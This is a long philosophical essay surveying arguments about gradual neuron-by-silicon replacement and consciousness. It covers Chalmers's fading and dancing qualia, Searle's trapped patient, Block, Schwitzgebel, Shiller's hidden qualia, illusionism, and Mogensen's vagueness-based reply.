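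The surgeon could also stop after replacing only the left visual cortex. Joe would then be like Zuboff's man with the device, except that the inside of Joe's device would copy the missing tissue neuron by neuron. He would hold up two red cards and say that they looked alike, and Chalmers would have to explain what is wrong with supposing that the one on the right looks like nothing to him.

### An empirical claim

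Chalmers objects that Joe would be unlike every conscious being we know of. Conscious beings can generally judge their own experience accurately when they have the necessary concepts, are thinking rationally and are not distracted. Chalmers treats this as an empirical regularity, and he thinks we have good reason to expect it to hold for Joe. He does not claim, as Zuboff does, that an unnoticed blank would be a contradiction.

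The evidence for the regularity is limited because every being whose judgements we have been able to consider has had a brain made entirely of living tissue. In all of them, so far as anyone can tell, changes in experience have gone together with changes in function. Only a case in which the material changed while the functional organization stayed the same could separate Chalmers's view from the biological view, and we have never observed one. A defender of the biological view can say that people usually judge their experience correctly because the same tissue produces both the experience and the judgement. On this account, the regularity should fail once a chip takes over producing the judgement.

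This reply is consistent, but we normally expect a well-supported regularity to continue unless we have reason to think otherwise, and the defender's only reason is her view that silicon cannot support experience. Chalmers claims no more than this. He calls his case a plausibility argument and compares it to Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that quantum theory seems to describe as both alive and dead. The thought experiment did not refute any interpretation of quantum theory, but defenders of every interpretation have to address it.

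Because Chalmers's argument relies on plausibility, the plausibility of its conclusion matters too. Chalmers extends the series beyond silicon. Tiny people could replace the neurons one at a time, as in Cuda's story, and then one person could take over the work of two, keeping written records of the state of each part. Eventually a single person would do all the work with a huge set of records. This resembles Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Chalmers accepts that the whole system, which is largely marks on paper, would have the experience of watching basketball, though the person updating the records would not.

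Some people will find it harder to believe that marks on paper have experience than to believe the story about Joe. They can argue that since the marks have no experience, experience must disappear somewhere in the series, however strange that seems. Chalmers can answer, as he did about the population of China, that intuitions about unfamiliar systems are unreliable. The claim that rational people can judge their own experience is better supported because it rests on many familiar cases. This answer favours Chalmers, though Joe is also an unfamiliar system.

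Because the claim is empirical, it supports a weaker form of functionalism than Zuboff's. Chalmers concludes that, under the laws of nature, the right functional organization is enough for experience. He calls this nonreductive functionalism, and it leaves open whether experience is anything more than functional organization. He adds that even a proof that Joe was logically impossible would not settle that question. Such a proof would show that if one system with a certain organization is conscious, then every system with that organization is. Our only basis for knowing that the first one is conscious is that we are conscious ourselves.

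### Searle's trapped patient

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle describes how a patient's experience could fade without his being wrong about it. As surgeons put more and more silicon into his brain, he finds that his conscious experience is shrinking. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he can't see anything and is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, outside his control, "I see a red object in front of me". As the operations continue, his experience shrinks to nothing, while his behaviour stays the same.

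If this could happen, the argument against fading would fail. The patient is rational and judges his experience correctly, so he fits the regularity that Chalmers relies on, but his beliefs no longer affect what he says. The series would then include fading experience but no partial zombies.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support his new beliefs, his amazement or his wish to cry out. Before the operations, the patient had ordinary thoughts about a basketball game. His remaining neurons helped support those thoughts, and each is doing exactly what it would have done without the surgery. Searle can hardly say that the chips support the new beliefs, since he doubts that silicon can support a mind. Chalmers thinks it might just seem plausible that silicon could turn a few experiences from red to blue, but not that it could turn "Nice basketball game" into "I seem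 to be stuck in a bad horror movie!"

Searle could answer that a neuron's contribution to belief depends on what surrounds it, and that the patient's neurons are now surrounded by chips. But the chips send them the same signals that the replaced neurons did, so silicon would be affecting belief without changing the activity of any neuron. Chalmers calls such an effect magical. The effect would also have to produce the right belief. The patient correctly comes to believe that he is going blind, yet nothing in his brain has responded to the loss of experience. If silicon could change beliefs in this way, he might just as easily have come to believe that he was going deaf.

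The patient's horror would also have to last through a series of thoughts. In Searle's story, he notices the loss, tries to speak, hears the wrong words and realizes that he has lost control. Each thought follows from the one before, and he must remember the earlier ones long enough to be appalled by them. Meanwhile, the neurons that normally carry thoughts and memories are carrying those of a man enjoying a red object or a basketball game. The horrified thoughts would need a separate physical process, but the stipulation that functional organization stays the same rules one out.

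Some dualists can avoid these problems by holding that a non-physical mind can form beliefs that correspond to nothing in the brain. Such a mind could be horrified while the brain functioned as usual. Searle is not that kind of dualist, so this view doesn't help him.

Searle's story is still easy to picture, probably because a different operation could lead to something like it. Suppose a surgeon cut the connections between a man's thoughts and his voice and attached his voice to a device that produced cheerful reports. If the man also lost his sight, he would know it and be unable to say so. But the parts of his brain that think would be getting abnormal signals, or none, from his visual system, so his functional organization would have changed. The principle of organizational invariance applies only when that organization is preserved, so it doesn't cover this case. Chalmers sets aside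 another outcome Searle imagines, in which silicon slowly paralyses the patient, for the same reason.

### Beliefs that include the experience they are about

Chalmers's reply to Searle assumes that a change of belief requires a change in how something functions. Some philosophers reject this for beliefs about one's own experience, and Chalmers later did too. In *The character of consciousness*, Chalmers (2010) discusses phenomenal concepts and phenomenal beliefs, which are the concepts and beliefs people form about what their experience is like. On his account, someone who attends to the look of a tomato can form a concept of that look that includes the look itself. When she thinks that her experience is like *this*, the quality of the experience helps determine what she is thinking.

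If so, two functional isomorphs with different experiences would have different beliefs. Joe looks at a red uniform and thinks that his experience is like *this*. He is attending to faint pink, so his belief is about faint pink and is true. When Chalmers has the same thought about the same uniform, he has a different belief. So strictly speaking, replacing neurons could change a person's beliefs without changing his functional organization. Chalmers's statement that there is no room for new beliefs is true only of beliefs that depend entirely on functioning.

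The later account of phenomenal belief still doesn't explain how Searle's patient could have the states Searle describes. Joe's new belief gives him no sense that anything is wrong. He will still judge that the uniform is vivid and looks the same as it did last week, because those judgements depend on comparison and memory, which work as they always have. Searle's patient has to believe that he is going blind, be amazed and want to cry out, all of which involves much more than attending to a quality.

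The account helps even less if the surgeons replace the visual neurons first. Joe would then have no visual quality to attend to, so he could not properly form a concept that needed one as a part. When he says that the uniform looks like *this*, he may have no complete thought about a look at all. He may therefore lack the belief that he sees red, but nothing has happened that would make him believe, as Searle's patient does, that he does not see red.

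The account may be more useful to defenders of partial zombies. Chalmers says that Joe would be massively mistaken about his experience, but if some of Joe's apparent beliefs about colour are really incomplete thoughts, he has fewer mistaken beliefs than Chalmers suggests. Joe would still say that the cards in his left and right hands looked alike, even though only one gave him a quality to think about, and he would not notice the difference between a complete thought and an incomplete one. This seems nearly as strange as a false belief. The account describes Joe's failure differently, but he is still rational, attentive and unable to tell that much of his experience is missing.

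### The switch

The fading qualia argument addresses whether an isomorph has experience, but it can't show that this experience is of the same kind as the original's. Suppose Robot has a blue experience wherever Chalmers has a red one. The systems between them might experience intermediate colours, and none would be badly wrong about its experience. They would still experience differences where they reported differences, and vivid colours where they reported vivid colours. They would merely use the word "red" for a quality that Chalmers would not call red, as anyone with inverted qualia already does.

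Chalmers therefore has a second argument, which he calls dancing qualia. He considers systems in which chips have replaced 10% of the brain, 20%, and so on up to 100%. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from one to the other, so at least one of the ten steps must make a difference that a person would notice if he had both experiences. Two of the systems must therefore differ in at most a tenth of their parts and have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, Chalmers takes one of them to be himself and calls the other Bill. Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a small region of neurons, and he sees blue where Chalmers sees red.

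A surgeon now puts a copy of Bill's silicon circuit into Chalmers's head as a backup. Both circuits receive the same inputs, so they stay in corresponding states, but a switch determines which one affects the rest of the brain. While the neurons are in control, Chalmers looks at an apple and sees red. When he flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over. He is now the same as Bill in every relevant respect, apart from some disconnected neurons, so he should see blue. If he flips the switch back and forth, the apple should appear to alternate between red and blue.

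He would not notice any change, because the rest of his brain receives the same signals whichever circuit is in control. He would not flinch, exclaim or even become distracted. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone could watch an apple with full attention and not notice its colour changing in his experience, so he concludes that Bill must see red too. The argument also works against absent qualia, since flipping the switch would then make the apple go from vivid to dull and back.

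Chalmers adds a worry for anyone who accepts dancing qualia. The molecules in a person's brain change all the time without affecting how it functions. If the quality of experience depended on such details, everyone's qualia might be dancing constantly without anyone knowing. This worry is most serious for the view that qualia depend on fine chemical details. Someone who thinks that experience requires living neural tissue can distinguish these changes from a change to silicon, because the tissue remains alive and neural throughout. She will reject Chalmers's view that the only principled place to draw a line is at functional organization.

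Aides objects that Chalmers might notice the switching. If chance affects what happens in the brain, two identical circuits with the same inputs could soon diverge and send out slightly different signals. Either set of signals would seem normal alone, but alternating between them could produce a flicker, like cutting back and forth between two slightly different videos. This would not help the defender of inverted qualia, because the flicker would also occur if both circuits were made of neurons, so it would not show that silicon had changed the apple's apparent colour. Isomorphs must also be in corresponding states, so the switch has to operate before the circuits diverge.

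Chalmers acknowledges several gaps in the argument. It does not rule out very small inversions, such as one between two neighbouring shades of dark red, because each of the ten steps could then be too small to notice. Replacing half the brain at once would make the steps larger, but it might also create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. He suggests that replacing 20% or 25% might be safe. If colour experience depends on one small area of the visual cortex, the switch could control that whole area and the problem would disappear. Differences at the unattended edge of vision could also escape notice, though it would be odd if qualia depended on the material there and nowhere else. A switch also cannot change a person's past, so it can't test the idea that experience depends on history.

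### Which of the two arguments is stronger

In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was much stronger than the fading qualia argument. A critic might bring herself to accept Joe, he wrote, but a striking change that someone watches without noticing is "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept". Mogensen reports that in a footnote published in 2010 Chalmers ranked the fading argument first, but does not give his reason. The new ranking fits his work on transferring minds to computers. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), drawn from a longer paper of 2010, discusses replacing the brain gradually, and Prinz (2013) describes Chalmers's case for the consciousness of digital copies as an appeal to the fading qualia argument.

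There are good reasons to prefer the fading argument, though they may not have been Chalmers's. To notice that the apple has changed colour, Chalmers has to compare how it looks now with how he remembers it looking a moment ago. If the silicon circuit also helps to produce remembered colours, he may remember the apple as blue when he sees it as blue, and so notice no change. His only mistake would then be about the past, and people often misremember even the very recent past. Joe's mistake is about the experience he is having now, so faulty memory can't explain it.

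The switch also adds little to the case against absent qualia. If Joe can mistake a dull experience for a vivid one, Chalmers will make the same mistake when the switch dulls his own experience, and so he will not notice the change. Someone who thinks Joe is possible should expect this, so the switch could persuade only people who reject that possibility, and they already have a reason to think that Robot is conscious. The switch is needed only to show that Robot's experience of red is the same as Chalmers's, which depends on the weaker assumption that people notice large changes in their experience.

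## The case that people could lose experience without noticing

Anyone who thinks the man with the device might be blind on his right side has to explain how a part could send all the right signals without contributing any experience, and why the man would not notice. The philosopher Ned Block has offered explanations for both.

### Why a part might do its job without adding experience

Block suspects that experience depends on the mechanisms inside the brain's parts as well as on what the parts do for one another. He made the case in a 2025 paper, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, and discussed it in January 2026 on a podcast hosted by the physicist Sean Carroll. He distinguishes a role, which is the abstract organization of causes and effects in a system, from its realizer, which is whatever physically fills that role. An electronic circuit, a set of relays and a box of gears can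 all add two numbers, so for addition the realizer makes no difference. Block asks whether the same is true of experience.

Experience might instead be like freezing. A computer could carry out every computation that corresponds to a liquid freezing without anything actually freezing. But a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. Block says we don't know whether experience is more like freezing or reasoning. If it is like freezing, the device could compute everything that the man's visual cortex computed and still leave the right side of his visual field blank.

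A critic may object that the process underneath a computation is often another computation. A circuit that adds numbers consists of simpler circuits, each of which also computes something. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post that summarizes the 2025 paper, Block admits this could lead to an argument but thinks anyone who keeps looking at lower levels will eventually reach processes that aren't computational. He suggests that these "subcomputational" processes may be necessary for experience.

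Block's main candidate is the way neurons signal. Signals are electrical within a cell and mostly chemical between cells, so the brain has to keep converting one kind into the other. Block contrasts this with comb jellies, which have an almost purely electrical nervous system at one stage of life. He suggests that they were an evolutionary dead end, while electrochemical signalling led to much more complex animals. He admits that the biology is unsettled and that the link to experience is speculative. Even if he is right about the jellies, a functionalist could say that chemical signalling helped because it allowed neurons to do more. To support Block's view, the chemistry would have to add something to experience beyond what it adds to functioning, and the history of comb jellies can't show that.

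*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* groups Block with the defenders of "meat-based" approaches to consciousness, but he does not think that meat is essential. Neurons work using ions such as calcium and potassium, and he allows that a different material with different ions might work similarly and also support experience. The chips in Chalmers's series signal to one another digitally and use chemistry only where they meet living tissue. If electrochemical signalling is necessary for experience, each chip removes some of what experience depends on.

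Block says we can judge whether an alien being is conscious only by extrapolating from ourselves, either from our computations or from the processes beneath them. He gives each option a probability of 50%, which is a weak reason to expect the man's right side to be blank. But the argument from replacement is meant to persuade undecided people, and Block's position is a coherent way to be undecided.

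Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for thinking, deciding and reporting. If the device supplies no experience, the man has lost phenomenal consciousness of everything on his right but still has access to it. Block thinks future machines might have access consciousness without any experience at all. He also thinks the reverse is conceivable, with experience occurring in an isolated piece of cortex whose owner has no access to it.

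### Whether Joe has a pathology

Chalmers thinks Joe is very unlikely to exist, because Joe would be wrong about almost everything he experiences despite having no functional pathology. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Block replies that Joe does have a pathology, because introspection is supposed to give people true beliefs about their experience and Joe's gives him false ones. Eric Schwitzgebel's *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) quotes Block as saying that Joe's pathology is "one of the conditions that makes introspection unreliable".

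Chalmers can call Joe healthy only if every pathology has to show up in a person's functional organization. Joe's organization is normal by stipulation, so on that definition of pathology nothing could be wrong with him. But the two sides disagree about whether a person's experience can go wrong while his functional organization stays normal, so Block thinks the definition begs the question.

He is right about the definition, but Chalmers could restate his argument without it. When people are badly wrong about their own experience, we can usually point to some other problem, such as distraction or muddled reasoning, that we could have discovered without knowing about the mistake. Joe's only symptom is the mistake itself, so the pathology proposed to explain it looks invented to save a theory. Block and Schwitzgebel agree that familiar cases are no precedent for unreliability on this scale.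 But we would have no precedent even if chips did cause it, because no surgeon has replaced half of anyone's brain with chips.

### Why trust Joe but not Robot?

Schwitzgebel's own objection concerns the people Chalmers wants to persuade, who are unsure whether Robot is conscious. Robot says that it sees vivid reds and yellows, but they don't accept this as evidence, because Robot would say so whether or not it had any experience. If they did accept it, they wouldn't need an argument. But Chalmers asks them to believe Joe when he says the same thing, even though Joe would also say it whether or not his experience had faded.

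Suppose that silicon cannot support experience, and that the last trace of it would disappear once chips had replaced 60% of the brain. Someone who distrusts Robot should also distrust a person at 60%. She then has to decide about a person at 55%, whose brain is nearly the same and whose words are exactly the same. She could start with Chalmers, whom everyone trusts, and extend her trust step by step towards Robot, or start with Robot and extend her distrust step by step towards Chalmers. Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the story that favours either direction. Chalmers's argument works only if she trusts the reports at whatever point the fading would occur, and he has given her no reason to do so.

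Saying that introspection is infallible doesn't help. Someone who believes this will conclude that if Robot has no experience, it isn't introspecting when it talks about red, only producing the words an introspecting person would produce. She will then wonder whether Joe is introspecting or only producing words.

Schwitzgebel also explains how the mistake would arise. He supposes that the brain contains an "Introspection Module", which sends queries to other regions and uses the replies to produce judgments about what the person is experiencing. In the man with the device, this module is living tissue and works as it always has. When it sends a query about the right side of the visual field, the device returns the signal that the visual cortex would have sent, and the man judges that he sees a red card there. If the device produces no experience, he is wrong, but his mistake is not mysterious.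 Schwitzgebel compares him to someone looking at a red tree through a mechanism that turns red light into green, who will think the tree is green even with excellent eyesight.

The real process is surely less tidy, as Schwitzgebel says. Still, defenders of partial zombies need a reason why people might be reliable about their experience in general but unreliable in this one situation, and his explanation provides one. It also answers the complaint that Joe's pathology is invented, because the chip causes his mistake, and anyone could find the chip by opening his skull.

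The comparison with the tree assumes that people learn about their experience from signals that something else could have sent. Many philosophers think this is wrong. A tree can look green without being green, but it is much harder to understand how the card could seem to have a vivid look while having no look at all. Schwitzgebel considers another model, on which a person experiences red whenever the module represents red, so no signal from elsewhere could mislead the person. A surgeon would have to replace the module itself to change the experience. Schwitzgebel argues that the person still might not notice a change of colour, because the silicon module would represent colours in functionally the same way, and the person would have no concept or memory that registered the difference. He compares this to blinking and failing to notice that a shade of maroon is now slightly different. He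 admits that the failure would be far larger with red and green, but he thinks the explanation would be similar.

The best reply to Schwitzgebel is that Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious by assumption. Robot may have no experience, in which case it has nothing to be right about. If the surgeon replaced Joe's visual neurons first, his hearing, memory and reasoning also still depend on living tissue. We ordinarily trust conscious, rational and attentive people about their experience. An undecided person therefore has a reason to start by trusting Joe that doesn't apply to Robot, so the two directions are not symmetrical.

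This restores some support for Chalmers's argument, but not enough. A man's awareness of his headache does not make him reliable about how a card looks. His judgement about the card is reliable only if it still depends on an experience of the card, and the surgeon has replaced the part that would connect them. Because the rest of his brain is healthy, there is good reason to trust him about the headache, but he would also respond to a false signal exactly as he would to a true one. An undecided person could reasonably trust what he says about his left side and suspend judgement about his right.

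None of this shows that silicon cannot support experience, and Schwitzgebel thinks it probably can. He prefers a different argument, which he calls Copernican. The universe probably contains many intelligent species with very different bodies, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were among the few that happened to be made of the right material for experience.

### Experiences that introspection would miss

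The case for unnoticed loss would be stronger if people already had experiences they knew nothing about. Derek Shiller argues in *Hidden Qualia* that they might. Hidden qualia are experiences that contribute to what it is like to be a person, and may be as vivid as any others, but that the person cannot discover by introspection. Shiller assumes that experiences are real and that believing one has an experience is no part of having it.

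Shiller gives four arguments that hidden qualia are possible. The first concerns someone absorbed in a lecture while an air conditioner hums. She plausibly hears the hum, although she forms no belief about hearing it until she attends to it. Other experiences may take more effort to notice, and Shiller thinks it would be arbitrary to allow experiences that are extremely hard to notice but none that are impossible to notice. The second, similarly, is that introspection often gives people only a vague and uncertain idea of an experience, and there seems to be no minimum amount that it must reveal. The third is that many animals probably have experiences but lack the concepts to form beliefs about them. The fourth relies on a principle associated with David Hume, that distinct things have no necessary connection. If an experience is distinct from the belief that one has it, the experience could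 occur without the belief.

The first two arguments are weaker than they look, because the end of a scale can differ in kind from everything before it. For example, reducing a coin's chance of landing heads makes heads impossible only when the chance reaches zero. The argument from animals is better, since most people who think frogs feel pain do not think frogs have beliefs about it.

Shiller goes further and argues that people probably do have hidden qualia. Human eyes miss ultraviolet light and very small objects because our ancestors could manage without seeing them. Introspection also evolved, and our ancestors had little use for knowing about every one of their experiences. Shiller describes five kinds that they could have missed:

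- The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to guide movement, contains a very large number of neurons and might produce experiences of its own, with few connections to the regions that form beliefs.
- The two hemispheres process much of the same information, so people might have some experiences twice.
- Neurons often fire at random, which might produce something like static on a radio.
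- Experience might continue in deep sleep, when the brain is active but memory and introspection may not be working.
- Some experiences might never change, and knowing about them would never give anyone a new reason to act.

No single item on this list is convincing, but Shiller argues that together they make it fairly likely that people have hidden qualia of some kind. Shiller gives no figures, but if each of the five had a 20% chance of existing and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 67%. They are probably not independent. All five require that an experience can occur without any belief about it, so someone who rejects that will reject the whole list.

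A person with hidden qualia has an experience he does not know about, whereas a partial zombie believes he has an experience that he lacks. Most of Shiller's arguments support only hidden qualia. A listener may overlook a hum, but it does not follow that someone could listen carefully to a hum and be wrong that he was hearing it. Hume's principle applies in both directions, so it also allows the belief to occur without the experience. But it shows only that this is possible in the broadest sense, and Chalmers already accepts that Joe may be possible in that sense.

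Hidden qualia would still weaken the argument from replacement. Suppose the cerebellum produces experience and a surgeon replaces it with a device that produces none. The patient loses some of his experience without noticing. He is not a partial zombie, because he never believed he had the experience he lost, and his case lacks the strangeness of the man comparing two red cards. So even if partial zombies are impossible, the argument would cover only the experiences a person is able to notice, and a replacement part might not preserve the rest.

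Shiller argues that people cannot rule out hidden qualia by saying that they simply know what their experience is like, and uses an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. Someone who glances at a grid of grey dots is not entitled to believe that none of them is a certain shade until she has looked through the grid, even if the belief is true. People cannot search their experience in this way for qualia that introspection cannot find. Chalmers accepts part of this argument, since he thinks people can wrongly believe that they are not having a certain experience.

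### How anyone would know

If a man can lose half of his visual experience without noticing, how does anyone know that this hasn't already happened to them? The man with the device could look up from a book and judge that the right side of the room looks normal, so making the same judgment doesn't show that a person still has the experience.

A post on the philosophy blog Vacchablogga considers several answers to this doubt and finds none satisfactory. We can't confirm that people are generally right about their experience by asking them, because their answers are what we want to check. We could see whether they contradict themselves, or whether they wince when they say they are in pain, but a partial zombie would pass both tests. We can't appeal to evolution either, because an animal that was wrong about its experience would leave as many offspring as a functionally identical one that was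 right. And if functionalism is false, we have no way to learn what percentage of materials support experience, so we can't assume that 99% do and that we would be very unlucky to consist of one that doesn't.

The post concludes that this gives philosophers a practical reason to reject partial zombies. Anyone who develops a theory of experience has to rely on knowledge of their own experience, unless the theory denies that experience exists. When developing the theory, they should therefore assume that a rational person who functions normally is not badly wrong about their own experience. It does not follow that they should let a surgeon replace their brain. Similarly, researchers might have to assume something about a drug to develop it, but that would be no reason to take the drug before anyone had tested it.

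Sydney Shoemaker used a similar worry to argue that qualia cannot be absent from a state that functions like an experience. His argument, in *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975), runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a state could have all the causes and effects of pain without feeling like anything.
2. Then the feeling of pain makes no difference to what pain causes, including a person's belief that she feels pain.
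3. But a person knows that she feels pain only if the feeling helps to cause her belief.
4. So if such a state were possible, nobody would know that they felt pain.

People obviously do know this, so Shoemaker concluded that such a state is impossible.

Block answered in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?* (1980) that the second step does not follow from the first. Even if some other state could produce the same belief, the feeling may still produce it in people who have the feeling. An ordinary person's belief that she is in pain can therefore have the right cause and count as knowledge.

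Block's answer preserves much of what Shoemaker thought was at risk. A woman who looks at a green tree in good light knows that it is green, although she would say the same about a red tree behind Schwitzgebel's mechanism. She doesn't need to be able to prove that no such mechanism is in front of her. Likewise, people with ordinary brains can know that they see both sides of a room. But they cannot tell, by attending to their experience, that they are not in the position of the man with the device. Zuboff's surgeon operated in secret, so the man has no reason to suspect that he is in that position.

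Chalmers's worry that everyone's qualia might be dancing all the time is harder to dismiss in this way, because it concerns ordinary brains. If the look of red changed whenever the molecules in a person's neurons did, many of her beliefs about how things looked a moment ago would be false, even if her brain were normal. Block could answer that the turnover of molecules does not change the signalling mechanism. But age and illness can slowly change such mechanisms, and he would have to say which of those changes affect experience.

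Block told Carroll that his own colour vision has become yellower because the lens of the eye yellows with age. Surgeons have replaced the lens in one of his eyes, so he can see the difference between the two. He can make this comparison because a yellow lens changes the signals that reach his brain. If a change in the brain affected his experience without affecting any signals, no comparison would reveal it.

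A more radical objection is that the idea of experience would have no content if people could lose experience without noticing. We may be unable to define or test for qualia, but we should at least know whether we have them. If a man could be completely blind without realizing it, it is unclear what "qualia" would still mean. Shiller's use of the word suggests an answer. He fixes its meaning by examples, such as the look of a ripe tomato or the pain of a stubbed toe, and leaves open how well people know what they have. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that there could be an unnoticed hum. It works less well for partial zombies, because they are wrong about the look of a red thing they are paying attention to, which is one of the examples that fix the meaning.

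### The illusionist conclusion

Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. They can take the puzzle about partial zombies as a sign that the idea of qualia behind it is flawed. Daniel Shabasson (2024) argues in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* that this idea requires both an experience and the person's awareness of what the experience is like, and that no account of how the two are related makes sense.

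To show what happens if a person's awareness of her experience can be mistaken, Shabasson imagines a chamber that alters her brain for ten minutes. On one setting, she is in excruciating pain, but it seems to her like intense pleasure, and she remembers it that way afterwards. On the other, she has intense pleasure that seems to her like excruciating pain. Shabasson is willing to bet that anyone would choose the first setting. If so, people care only about how their experience seems to them, and the experience itself plays no further role.

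If he is right, the man with the device has lost nothing worth having. It seems to him that his right side looks normal, and the experience that Block thinks might be missing would have made no difference to how things seemed. Shabasson makes a similar point about experiences a person is not aware of. He imagines an anaesthetic that lets pain occur during knee surgery but stops the patient from being aware of it, and claims that nobody could care whether they got this drug or one that prevented the pain. He would therefore deny that Shiller's hidden qualia, or Block's experience in an isolated piece of cortex, were experiences.

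Realists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness is real, do not have to accept these verdicts. People often care about things they will never find out, such as whether a friend has betrayed them. Similarly, a patient could prefer the drug that prevents pain even though she could never tell which drug she had received. The chamber case is harder for realists. Those who accept partial zombies have to say that the occupant might be in agony while it seems to her throughout that she is enjoying herself, and most people will wonder what makes her state agony.

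Realists could avoid this by saying that awareness of experience is never mistaken. That rules out partial zombies, but Shabasson thinks it creates another problem. He quotes the philosopher Joseph Levine, who finds it impossible to separate the look of red from the awareness of it, but also impossible to explain how the two could be inseparable. Levine thinks realists still have to solve this puzzle, while Shabasson sees it as a reason to give up realism.

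Block told Carroll that the reality of consciousness seems plain to him from personal experience. He can consistently be certain that he has experience while allowing that he might be wrong about its extent. Block thinks Joe could be wrong about almost everything he experiences, though Joe would also say that the vividness of his experience was plain. Joe does have some experience, and his mistake concerns how much he has and what it is like. Robot, which may have no experience at all, would also say it was certain that it had experience.

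## The case that experience does not disappear part by part

Block and Schwitzgebel defend the biological view by allowing that Joe could be badly wrong about his own experience. Mogensen argues that someone who finds that unbelievable can still consistently doubt that silicon can support experience. On his account, Joe's experience is never faded or partial during the replacement, so he is never conscious but wrong about what he experiences. The account assumes that it can be vague whether someone is conscious, and it assumes holism about experience, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole.

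### Chalmers and the paradox of the heap

Arguments that reach their conclusion through many tiny changes are notoriously unreliable. For example, a million grains of sand make a heap, and taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If that is right, a single grain is a heap too. A similar argument could be made about consciousness: Chalmers is conscious, and replacing one neuron never makes a conscious person unconscious, so Robot is conscious.

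Chalmers says his argument differs from heap arguments, whose force comes from ignoring the vague cases between heaps and non-heaps. He accepts that experience might fade by degrees, and objects only to the idea that Joe would be so wrong about it. He even seems to allow that one neuron could make the difference between a very faint experience and none, which is inconsistent with a heap argument.

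Mogensen accepts that Chalmers is not using a heap argument, but he thinks vagueness allows a third possibility besides fading and sudden loss. Midway through the series, it may be indeterminate whether Joe still has his original, vivid experience of bright red or has no experience at all. It would still be determinate that he has no other experience, so he would never see tepid pink.

Mogensen compares Joe to a bronze statue of Aristotle that its admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing its shape. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but still determinate that there is no bronze of any other philosopher.

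The biological view can treat experience in the same way. Suppose that Joe's experience of the game is a pattern of neural activity across his whole brain, much as water is liquid H₂O and not any clear, drinkable liquid. The chips preserve the pattern, so Joe's experience can't become duller by changing into a different pattern. But as chips replace more of his brain, it becomes less clear that the pattern is a pattern of brain activity, because the meaning of "brain" doesn't specify how much of a brain must be neural.

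### A replacement in one hundred steps

Suppose surgeons replace Joe's brain in 100 equal steps. The phrase "brain activity" clearly applies up to step 40 and clearly doesn't apply from step 60 on, but its meaning doesn't determine where to draw the line in between. That leaves 20 admissible cut-offs, from just after step 40 to just after step 59.

According to supervaluationism, one of the main theories of vagueness, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible cut-off and false if it is false on every one. Otherwise it is neither. Some supervaluationists add that a sentence's degree of truth is the share of cut-offs on which it is true. If Joe's experience is a pattern of brain activity, this gives the following values:

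| Step | "Joe has the full experience" | "Joe has a duller experience" | "Joe has no experience" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At step 30, all 20 cut-offs are still to come. At step 50, ten remain, so it is half true that Joe has the full experience. At step 70, none remain. Between steps 40 and 60, each replacement lowers the claim's degree of truth by 0.05.

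A degree of 0.5 means that Joe sees the uniforms as vividly as ever on half the cut-offs and sees nothing on the other half, not that the colours look half as bright.

There is no single step at which Joe determinately loses the experience all at once. For example, "Joe has the experience at step 50 and lacks it at step 51" is true only when the cut-off is placed just after step 50, so its degree of truth is 0.05. The corresponding sentence for any other pair of neighbouring steps has a degree of truth of 0.05 or 0.

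Joe is never a partial zombie either, because he is not both conscious and badly mistaken on any cut-off. At step 50, he has the full experience and describes it correctly on ten of the cut-offs, and on the other ten he has no experience, so no conscious person is there to be wrong. If he says that he is definitely conscious, he is wrong, but Mogensen points out that Chalmers's regularity is about how well conscious beings judge their experience. We have no uncontroversial examples of beings whose consciousness is indeterminate, so we have no evidence about how well they judge.

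This answers the dilemma as Chalmers states it, but the result is awkward. The sentence "at some step, Joe goes from full experience to none" is true on every cut-off, because the cut-offs differ only in which step that is. A supervaluationist must therefore say that the loss happens at some step, but deny, for each particular step, that "the loss happens at this step" is true. Mogensen acknowledges this and offers a second answer, partly for readers who find it troubling.

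The first answer also works best for people who think experience is a kind of brain activity. For them, if it is unclear whether Joe has the right kind of brain activity, it is also unclear whether he has the experience. Chalmers thinks laws of nature connect experience to physical systems, and such a law might specify an exact amount of neural tissue even though our phrase "brain activity" doesn't. Someone who accepts his view can't infer that experience is vague just because the phrase is.

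### Whether consciousness can be vague

Many philosophers think that consciousness can't have borderline cases. Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares being conscious to a light being on. The light may be bright or dim, but if it gives off any light at all, it is on. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the same intuition. Drowsiness isn't a counterexample, because being only partly awake is still definitely like something (*4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, Brains Blog).

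Simon also gives an argument that nobody can be a borderline case of consciousness. He holds that for any borderline case of any word, some description of the case would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, learning that a man is 5'10" may show her why he is a borderline case of "tall". But if zombies are conceivable, she could know the position of every neuron and chip in Joe's head at step 50 and still coherently suppose that he had no experience at all. That description therefore wouldn't show her that he was borderline, and Simon argues that no other kind of description would either.

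A physicalist could reply that understanding a word does not always reveal what makes a case borderline. Someone who knew no chemistry could use the word "water" competently without seeing why a mixture of H₂O and some look-alike liquid was a borderline case. If scientists have to discover what experience is, they may also have to discover where it is vague. Simon would presumably say that such a speaker is not competent enough, but then it is less clear that a fully competent speaker could still conceive of zombies.

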